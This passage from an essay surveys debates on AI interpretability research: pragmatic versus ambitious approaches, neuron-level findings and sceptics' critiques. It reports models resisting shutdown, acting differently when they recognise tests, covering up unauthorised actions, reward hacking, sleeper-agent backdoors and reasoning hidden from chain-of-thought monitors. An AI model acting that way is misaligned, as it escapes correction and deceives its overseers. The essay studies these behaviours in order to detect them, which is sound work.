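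The team read the chain of thought instead. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. To test this, the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini always complied after that, so they investigated no further.

Nanda's team had found the cause of a known fault and confirmed it with a repair, without looking inside the model. But the explanation has limits. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could not examine those models and could only guess that they treat a shutdown script as another coding puzzle.

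Cases like this led the team to drop its earlier view that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous. It now thinks that white-box and black-box methods can both mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to prove one's own hypothesis wrong. Nanda had argued in May that interpretability was too unreliable to be the only safeguard. His team later went further, saying that a result deserves no extra trust just because it came from looking inside a model.

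Sometimes, though, the simplest method that works is a white-box one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed Anthropic's alignment tests largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Nanda (2025) used this as a main example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, and they didn't need a sparse autoencoder because the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

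### What the team got wrong about sparse autoencoders

That last detail was uncomfortable for Google DeepMind, whose team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and would have expected them at the time to make this sort of steering easier. The team had hoped to turn any state of a model into something a person could read. It now says it made significant tactical errors and progressed much more slowly than it could have.

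The team's mistake was in how it measured progress. It tracked how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of active features, and it found designs that did better. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the team could not say how much error was acceptable or what an autoencoder with that much error was good for. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether its original hope was justified.

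The team learned much more once it tried to use the autoencoders for practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. But they were good for finding things nobody had been looking for. For instance, two researchers studying hallucination came across features for familiar names, much like those Anthropic traced in Claude.

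The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are for researchers who do not yet know what they want to study, and that those who do should build a dataset for the purpose. It did not call sparse autoencoders useless, but it cut back its work on them because they did not justify the field's level of investment. They can sometimes reveal something unexpected, which is important for an auditor searching for unknown faults, but they may still miss most of the faults in a model.

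### Anthropic's team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement a year after Nanda's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically worked mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The Dallas study was part of that work. Over the past year, the team had moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of detail.

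Lindsey puts less weight than Nanda's team on disappointment with the old methods and more on demand for the work. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape future models. AI systems, including Claude, had by then attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Somebody had to find out why and explain it to the public. Doing so often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision, and the team had put a lot of effort into answering these questions.

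His other reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, a monitor that reads its text will miss more of that reasoning.

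This is a problem for the advice to read the chain of thought first. The method worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model's confusion appeared in its chain of thought. Nanda acknowledged in 2025 that a chain of thought can fail to reflect a model's real reasoning, but he expected a model to need it for tasks at the limit of its ability. That may still be true, but as models improve, a newer model may not need written reasoning for a task that required it of an older one. A portfolio that relies heavily on written reasoning will then lose one of its best parts, and researchers will have to rely more on white-box methods, whether or not those methods are ready.

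### What the teams still hope for

Lindsey names two applied directions alongside basic science on how models think and generalise. One is monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, and the other is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding root causes means explaining a known fault. Monitoring is closer to searching for unknown faults, because a monitor has to catch misbehaviour that nobody has reported, although its designers still have to decide what kinds of thought it should look for. The basic science could help with both, and most of the old ambition remains there.

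Nanda's team hopes to explain suspicious behaviour and to discover behaviour that nobody expected. In one project, it looked for anything strange in transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. Reading them was enough to find some evaluation awareness and what the team called model frustration, with lines such as "My trust in reality is fading". The team's other goals, such as probes that monitor for misuse using little compute, involve detecting or controlling behaviour more than explaining it.

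Neither team says it expects to be able to certify soon that a model has no serious fault. Nanda doubts that anyone will manage it without a breakthrough. Work that pays off 6 to 18 months after December 2026 will do so between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it may come too late for Amodei's 2027 goal.

The teams also work differently. Nanda's team tries to learn within about two weeks whether an idea is promising, and to drop it if not. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team prefers to explore and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Its work on evaluation awareness began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda's team admires these results but doubts that most people could copy the method, because few have such early access to new models or such good judgement about what to pursue.

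### Whether modest aims amount to giving up

Google DeepMind raises this objection to its own work and answers, "Maybe?" It admits to giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but says it feels great about its actual goal of making AGI go well. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was not persuaded. In a comment on the post, he argued that choosing research by its expected impact within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin, he said, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them.

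Ngo then extended the complaint to AI safety research in general, where "everyone sure seems to have given up". He thought much of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Instead it did what he called "marginalist" work, such as evaluations, forecasts and frightening demonstrations. He later clarified that pragmatic interpretability was not his main target. He considered it more principled than that work, but still a step in the same direction.

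Nanda's team thanks Rohin Shah for having been right about many of its points long before the team was. Shah wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people really believe marginal work can greatly reduce the risk, and he thought nearly all progress happens this way. Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but did expect major reductions in risk. In one reply, a participant listed methods that could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, including chain-of-thought monitoring and the interpretability of reasoning models, but conceded that people might not know in advance that these had worked.

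Ngo answered that he regretted the word "marginalist", which had conflated two of his worries. One was about work whose main product is evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The other was about engineering that tries to make models more aligned without a scientific understanding of them. Ambitious interpretability had aimed at that understanding. He thought pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering but might in practice mostly produce evidence for persuasion. A method that stops models from acting differently when tested could help fix them, or it could just yield more alarming test results to show people. He also withdrew the general charge of giving up, and said he should have written something like giving up on "the most fundamental aspects of the problem".

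Ngo and his critic still disagreed about the role of luck. Ngo thinks that engineering may reduce the risk, but only if people get lucky, and that it can also do harm. His critic found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's view that the chance of doom is below 50%. If the outcome is that uncertain, many modest improvements ought to shift the odds, and engineering should be able to supply some of them. Ngo's best answer is that good science would let people know in advance that a solution works.

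He is right to ask for that when the goal is to certify a model. A developer deciding whether to release a very powerful system needs to know beforehand that it is safe, and neither a repaired prompt nor a steered test can establish this. His standard is needlessly strict for debugging, since the people who fixed Gemini's confusion could see that the fix had worked. It is also unclear whether curiosity would serve safety better. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity was, until recently, the main force behind the AI progress that made safety research necessary.

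## Researchers who still aim at full understanding

Some researchers aim as high as Amodei does, and a few aim higher. Chris Olah described ambitious hopes for the field in Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), two years before Amodei's essay, but said they depended on solving superposition. More recently, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, has argued that full understanding is worth pursuing even though it may be impossible. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks full understanding may be much easier than almost everyone expected.

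### Gao's debugger

Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025, at about the time Nanda's team announced its change of direction. In it, he defends the attempt to "fully understand how neural networks work". He was giving his personal opinion, which he said was not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao's first reason comes from programming. A programmer looking for a bug can make the program print a few values as it runs, but each attempt gives only a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, may behave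 just like one that isn't.

Gao also wants knowledge that will apply to future models, because AGI will probably be very different from current ones. He thinks that many pragmatic safety methods are like repairing software by changing settings until it works again. People who do this don't know why the repair worked, so they can't tell when it will fail. Gao thinks that researchers who use such methods are just hoping the methods will last long enough. If they understood why a method worked, they would have a better idea of which changes might break it.

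Gao agrees with Nanda's team that a field needs measurable progress, but he thinks ambitious interpretability can provide it. To test a feature, researchers can write an explanation of when it is active, use the explanation to predict its activity, and replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. They can test a circuit by disrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

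Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao concludes that researchers should use weaker tests for now and gradually make them harder. He admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a result that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one.

His evidence of progress is a comparison with a 2022 study that explained one simple behaviour in a language model. The explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the study did not cover the model's neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand the result in a day.

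However, Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied one that already existed. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that his methods will extend to existing models. Even in his team's models, a randomly chosen neuron is much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team picked out. He also accepts that this approach can't scale to the most capable models by itself. He hopes it could produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

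### What full understanding would require

One commenter on the post asked what Gao's goal meant. If it meant that a person could answer any question about a model, the commenter thought it was unattainable, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than a person can keep in mind. Perhaps the person could look up the relevant details for each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned it, which would again require understanding the whole model.

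The remaining option is to accept good arguments that fall short of proof. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this approach, but self-repair and similar effects had made it hard in practice. The approach also sounded a lot like pragmatic interpretability.

These objections matter less for debugging a model than for certifying one, since programmers regularly find bugs in software that no one person fully understands. The commenter liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, but objected to justifying it by the benefits of achieving something that is probably impossible.

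A mathematician raised another possibility in the comments, that researchers might explain a model's behaviour on each small region of its data and still have no explanation that covers all the data. They could then keep producing good explanations like the one for Dallas without ever reaching the full understanding Gao wants.

A supporter of Gao's argued in a comment that pragmatic methods can achieve only so much. Like Amodei in his footnote, the supporter warned that a model may learn to hide whatever developers train against. The supporter thought that people who understood a problem could correct its cause and would have less need to suppress the signal. But the supporter defined a "promising" line of research as one that could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team wants results sooner, so the disagreement is partly about how much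 time is left.

### The cat, the car and the V

The best-known neuron in interpretability, from Google's 2014 image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers including Cammarata and Olah presented it in 2020 as an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and the example helped persuade the field that neurons were the wrong thing to study.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata says they misread the neuron. He had looked at its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they had in common, which was a V shape. Fox faces and the corners of pool tables also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats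 and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix concepts have a history that explains the mixture. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones. Superposition is nearly the opposite idea, because the concepts it groups together are unrelated. Cammarata helped to propose both explanations, and now thinks the field chose the wrong one.

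The V shape is weak evidence by itself, because someone who looks long enough can find a theme in almost any collection of things. An example in Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, shows how easily this happens, although he means it to illustrate Cammarata's idea. He imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then suggests that they all come from Italy.

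Cammarata's experiments on image models are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were when he trained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mixed unrelated concepts because they lacked the capacity to represent them separately, the smallest versions should have mixed them most, but their neurons instead covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

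These results concern image models, and superposition could still occur in language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it there as "a hypothesis, not an established fact", although much of the field had built its methods around it. The survey points out that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons, and that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

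### What the percentages measure

In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

The sample is large enough that chance alone would usually move the result by no more than about four percentage points. But he changed both the tools and the standard between the two measurements. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi makes the same complaint about comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's even higher figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of that model's neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

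A pole is one side of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. A neuron that does one job when its activity is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative would therefore count as two successes, so the percentage of whole neurons with a single job could be lower than 90%.

The result also depends on how much weak activity the researcher counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says all this himself, and calls the audit preliminary and the essay a "working hypothesis". He included a single number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. He also suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this "highly speculative".

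Excited readers were less careful, and one OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were calmer. An observer quoted by thezvi said Gao was among those who thought the essay was merely fine. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits when people believe models are readable.

### The technical paper and the outside tests

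Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the one behind the 90% figure. All five authors, including Cammarata, are at Goodfire, so the paper is not an independent replication.

They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. The model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token, a word or part of a word. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the active experts. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what each neuron did in different contexts and found that most had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than its others.

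AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. The researchers then tested the descriptions, which is the best protection against finding themes that aren't there. Another model used each description to predict the neuron's behaviour, and could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron.

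These are good results, but telling relevant text from random text is fairly easy. A harder test would use passages that resemble the neuron's topic but shouldn't activate it. The 73% also applies only to strong activity. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activity matters most, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a test by outsiders, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. Even if every neuron in a larger model is easy to describe, explaining one prediction may involve far more neurons.

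*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is more encouraging. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can make the same contribution in contexts that have little in common. For example, one neuron promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

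Neither study repeated Cammarata's count for Qwen3-32B, so the 90% figure still has no independent check. The studies do support the narrower claim that neurons are easier to study than most researchers had believed.

### What a list of neurons would leave out

Nanda thinks the narrower claim changes little. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of the examples still look like mixtures.

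His more important objection is that a neuron whose role seems clear may do something else in combination with others. That objection would hold even if the definition were strict. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups. The "John" neuron is a harmless example, because a researcher who knows that it promotes the name still has to look at other neurons to find out which John the name refers to.

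Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. In a crossword, each solved clue makes the ones that cross it easier, and he expects the same of a network, where every explanation has to fit those around it. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out something vague such as deception. Larger models should help, because their neurons have narrower functions that are easier to recognise.

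This is a good reason to expect the work to speed up, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda. A crossword solver can see every square that is still empty. Someone mapping a network can count the neurons that have no description, but has no similar list of which described neurons are dangerous in combination.

### Whether comparisons select against understanding

Supporters of ambitious work also worry about how the field chooses which research to continue. Pragmatic researchers often compare interpretability tools with black-box ones. One critic of their approach, who expects scores to draw attention away from understanding, thinks this comparison is unfair because interpretability researchers must do the extra work of studying a model's internals but get credit only for a better final score.

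In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team that cared only about that score would choose the classifier and stop studying neurons. But Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study unlearning, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A test score alone could easily miss this, since a model may do badly on questions about a subject whether it has lost the knowledge or is only failing to use it.

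The critic's argument is weaker against comparisons in general. A developer who needs to detect harmful text should use the better detector, and researchers learned from the disappointing comparisons of 2024 and 2025 that they had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. The harm comes from also using a comparison of detectors to judge how well a tool explains why a safety method fails, since a tool can be the worse detector and still be the best way to find that out.

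### Larger aims, later dates

Gao gives no date for full understanding and says that it "might not even be possible". He defends the research as a big bet with a big payoff. Cammarata comes closest to a forecast when he writes that interpretability might be far more tractable than people assumed, "possibly in the near term". This claim is part of the step he calls highly speculative.

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho has an even broader aim. He wants to find problems in a model, trace them to their causes and fix them with precise edits. He agrees with Amodei that interpretability is in a race with AI's capabilities, but he calls the timeline "uncertain" and says success is not guaranteed.

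Amodei's 2027 goal is more modest than any of these aims, because a tool could detect most problems without fully explaining a model or repairing it. It is also the only one with a deadline. If Cammarata is right, researchers might be able to describe most of a model's neurons by then, but they would still have to show that the descriptions help find faults. Shone and Dunlap have made a start by using neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in open models that researchers had trained to have them.

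## The sceptics' case: the effort belongs elsewhere

Some critics think interpretability gets far more attention than its results deserve. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the first full case for this view in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He taught the subject and had come to think he had sent too many students into it. Nanda had published a list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them.

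Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott attacked the mechanistic branch in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), three weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. Stephen Casper of MIT has a narrower complaint, that researchers seldom test their tools the way an engineer would. He works in the field himself and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda, Lindsey and many others. None of these critics wants the research to stop, though Segerie, Hendrycks and Hiscott want less of it and Casper mostly wants it done differently.

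### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact and the whole has properties that no part has. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large AI model is also a complex system. Its parameters fill terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress the model's behaviour about a billionfold, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large.

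A summary can still capture the main patterns, but it will leave out the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, full understanding is impossible, and reliable detection probably is too. Debugging would still be possible, because finding out why Claude invents facts about a person with a familiar name requires understanding only one mechanism.

A commenter on Segerie's post who had worked on circuit complexity, a branch of computer science, made a more formal version of the argument. A circuit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations, so even listing what it does for each one takes exponential time. With 300 inputs, the table would have more rows than the observable universe has atoms. A circuit that adds two numbers has just as long a table with the same number of inputs, but a child can learn its rule. A short explanation exists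 if the circuit has a regular structure, so the strength of the argument depends largely on whether training produces that kind of structure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that networks contain processes a person could grasp. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* suggests a way to deal with the problem of size. Low-level mechanisms, such as those that associate names, might be separable from higher-level ones, such as a representation of a chess position, and researchers could then study each level by itself. The essay concedes that this may be hard to prove. A plausible story is enough to answer the claim that interpretability can't work, but a funder also needs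 to know how likely the story is.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, is more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and he notes that biologists haven't given up. A network's inner workings emerge from training rather than direct design, but researchers do have an advantage over biologists because they can record every activation and run the model again with one thing changed. Segerie accepts this but still thinks the advantage is not enough.

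The weather example also supports the other side more than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, because meteorologists can explain a storm well in terms of pressure and temperature. The argument from complexity is therefore strong against explaining a whole model neuron by neuron, but much weaker against explaining it at a higher level.

### When there is nothing to find

Segerie mainly criticises "enumerative safety", the plan to list all of a model's features and inspect them for dangerous ones. If a feature responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may only be able to recognise a gun. Segerie thinks nobody can tell which by looking at single features, because the properties people worry about, such as an ability to hack, belong to the system's behaviour as a whole. Part of the explanation may even lie outside the model, since an AI that looks up a recipe and follows it will do things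 nobody could have predicted from its parameters alone.

He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, who suggests that a model might be willing to seize power without ever having thought about it, much as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. An auditor would find no deceitful thought in such a model because it would not have had one yet. This is a serious problem for Amodei's hope of catching a model in the middle of such a thought. If Hubinger is right, even an accurate reading of a model's current thoughts will not reliably reveal what it would do in a new situation, though a full understanding of the model might.

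Segerie wrote in 2023 that researchers were nowhere near being able to detect deception with interpretability. A commenter later replied that this was true then but "simply no longer true as of 2025", and cited OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. OpenAI had studied a version of GPT-4o that practised reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a grading system to get a high score. Neither this version nor the original showed any misalignment on the main behavioural measure, but a sparse autoencoder showed that a "toxic persona" feature was more active in the reward-hacking version.

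This is the sort of warning Amodei wants, since the behavioural measure did not detect the problem. But the researchers already knew which model had the bad habit, and they had a normal model to compare it with. An auditor of a new model may have neither. A more active feature could also be a false alarm, so it justifies further investigation but not a diagnosis.

### A decade of disappointments

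Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". They begin in 2015 with feature visualisations, pictures that show what activates a neuron in an image model. The neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and pictures that nobody had hand-picked were hard to interpret. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model, did worse. In 2020, researchers set whole layers of a model to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the model had learned.

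Interpretability research on language models had similar problems. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different body of text. In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay's last example is sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind cut back its work on them in 2025, though one version of the essay says it cut back on mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

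A bad record counts against forecasts that assume the field will continue on its current trajectory, including Amodei's bet, but it doesn't show that understanding is impossible. It would also count against expecting modest uses if the field had produced none.

Potts thinks this charge is unfair. In 2013, two researchers used a new interpretability method to develop what was then one of the best image classifiers. The discovery of induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence, later led to better designs for a different type of model. These uses are real, but they made models more capable and not obviously safer. Potts also counts informal studies of how networks learn as interpretability. Interpretability defined that broadly has obviously been useful, but that is little evidence of the value of tracing circuits.

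He also argues from history. Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, so he is reluctant to dismiss anything outright. His examples are all fields that recovered, however, so they show that such dismissals can be wrong but not how often they are.

### Casper's engineering tests

Casper thinks an interpretability tool should help people predict how a model will handle new inputs, control what it does, or replace it with a simpler system that does the same job. He complains that researchers instead explain how small networks perform toy tasks. A person can easily guess the mechanism for such a task, but people use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down.

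Casper also wants fair comparisons with other methods. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration impressed him, but he thought it was an easy test, because Anthropic could choose an edit that its method happened to do well. In a reply to a commenter on *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), he said he would rather researchers fixed a list of edits in advance, tried to make them, and compared the results with those of ordinary techniques, such as further training.

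Before Anthropic published its May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper gave a probability, p, to each of ten things it might achieve. His scoring rule gave the paper 1 − p for each success and subtracted p for each failure, and the paper scored −0.74. It achieved three of the ten, so the score implies that he expected 3.74. The shortfall was small, but the paper missed the achievement that matters most for safety, which was to find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could.

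Casper's criticism applies to claims that the tools are already useful. It doesn't show that they never will be, and he says exploratory work should continue. One commenter defended Anthropic, arguing that somebody had to find out whether the method worked on large models and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. That is a good reason to have run the experiment, but it doesn't justify skipping the comparison.

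Casper later conceded that one study had just about met his standard for useful engineering. In that study, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, and taught them to skilled human players. He did not think any study had yet met his highest standard, a net benefit for safety.

### Whether simpler methods are enough

Segerie thinks that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. If a company announced that it had found deception in a model, he would expect the company to have used ordinary prompting. This argument counts against even the modest aims, because a debugging tool that works is still a waste of effort if an easier one works as well.

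Potts finds the argument hard to answer on safety. In 2025 GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. OpenAI noticed this in the model's behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knew, no study of circuits or activations played a part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. A much better candidate for one came soon afterwards, when Anthropic exposed bad behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

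Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. But he would make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. On this view, Segerie's funding advice could be wrong even if he is right about which method is better today.

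Hubinger replied to Segerie along similar lines. Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but had left out his opinion that the other methods are even harder. Hubinger was particularly doubtful about reading a model's chain of thought, since a model need not write down its deception legibly. His reply is stronger now than it was in 2023, given what Lindsey reported in 2026 about models that do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

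### False comfort

Segerie also worries that partial understanding feels like more than it is. He says that after five hours of studying induction heads, he believed he understood much more about language models than he did. A developer could make the same mistake with a map of a model's features and release the model too soon.

Casper thinks publicity makes this worse. He suspected Anthropic of "safety washing", or using research to look responsible without making its products safer. He pointed to a policy memo from the venture capital firm a16z, which claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Several commenters blamed a16z, since Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Casper called their replies "basically fair", but he still thought broad claims in Anthropic's paper had contributed to the misconception.

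Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, goes further in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*. He calls the work of Olah's team brilliant but says that for now it is more useful to AI companies as safety-washing than it is for reducing existential risk.

Even if all this is true, it shows only that a modest success can do harm if people treat it as a guarantee, not that interpretability fails at any of its aims. Researchers can reduce that risk by saying how little a clean result proves, as Lindsey and colleagues did, though they have less control over how investors and governments interpret their work.

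### Studying models from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty, then amplify or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that individual components can't matter very much, because a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They say representation engineering has already made models more honest, more resistant to attack, and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. This evidence comes from work by Hendrycks and his colleagues, so Casper's demand for fair comparisons applies to it too.

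This is still interpretability when researchers use it to explain what a model does, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves call it "top-down interpretability". In practice it looks much like the probes and steering that Nanda's team recommends. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that Amodei's MRI analogy fits their approach better than the mechanistic one, since an MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

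The two approaches may also be harder to separate than the essay implies. One reader described his own study of a small Llama model further trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features that this training had produced in one layer, 13 had almost no effect when the researchers removed them. But when they grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. They used a sparse autoencoder, a mechanistic tool, to find the sort of broad pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from the reader's account of his own work.

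### Prevention instead of inspection

Segerie wants a world in which nobody needs to look inside a model. Developers would keep models reasoning in plain English that people can read. They could also build a powerful system from weaker models that message one another in English. A commenter objected that such messages might carry hidden meanings, and Segerie acknowledges that possibility for written reasoning in general.

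Segerie would put even more effort into governance, including audits, licensing and tests for dangerous capabilities. He argues that people understand atomic bombs perfectly well and are still in danger from them. Rohin Shah replied that some of Segerie's objections would apply to any method of building aligned AI. That is true of the bomb argument, which favours governance over technical safety work in general, not just over interpretability.

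Segerie complained more specifically that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were about interpretability in June 2023. An organiser answered that the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering skills. Richard Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably overdoing interpretability, but he strongly disagreed with Segerie's post. He considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning and argued, as he later did about Google DeepMind's change of direction, that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough. Segerie answered that this "proves too much", since it would justify almost any research. Ngo's argument is a reason for some people to work on interpretability, but it offers no way to decide how many should.

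### What the critics have changed their minds about

Segerie reviewed his own post around the end of 2024 and gave rough probabilities that his claims had been right. He thought he had been basically wrong that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish, and probably wrong that it would do much to make AI more capable. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He was very surprised by how well Anthropic's simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. But he wanted to know whether the probes would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

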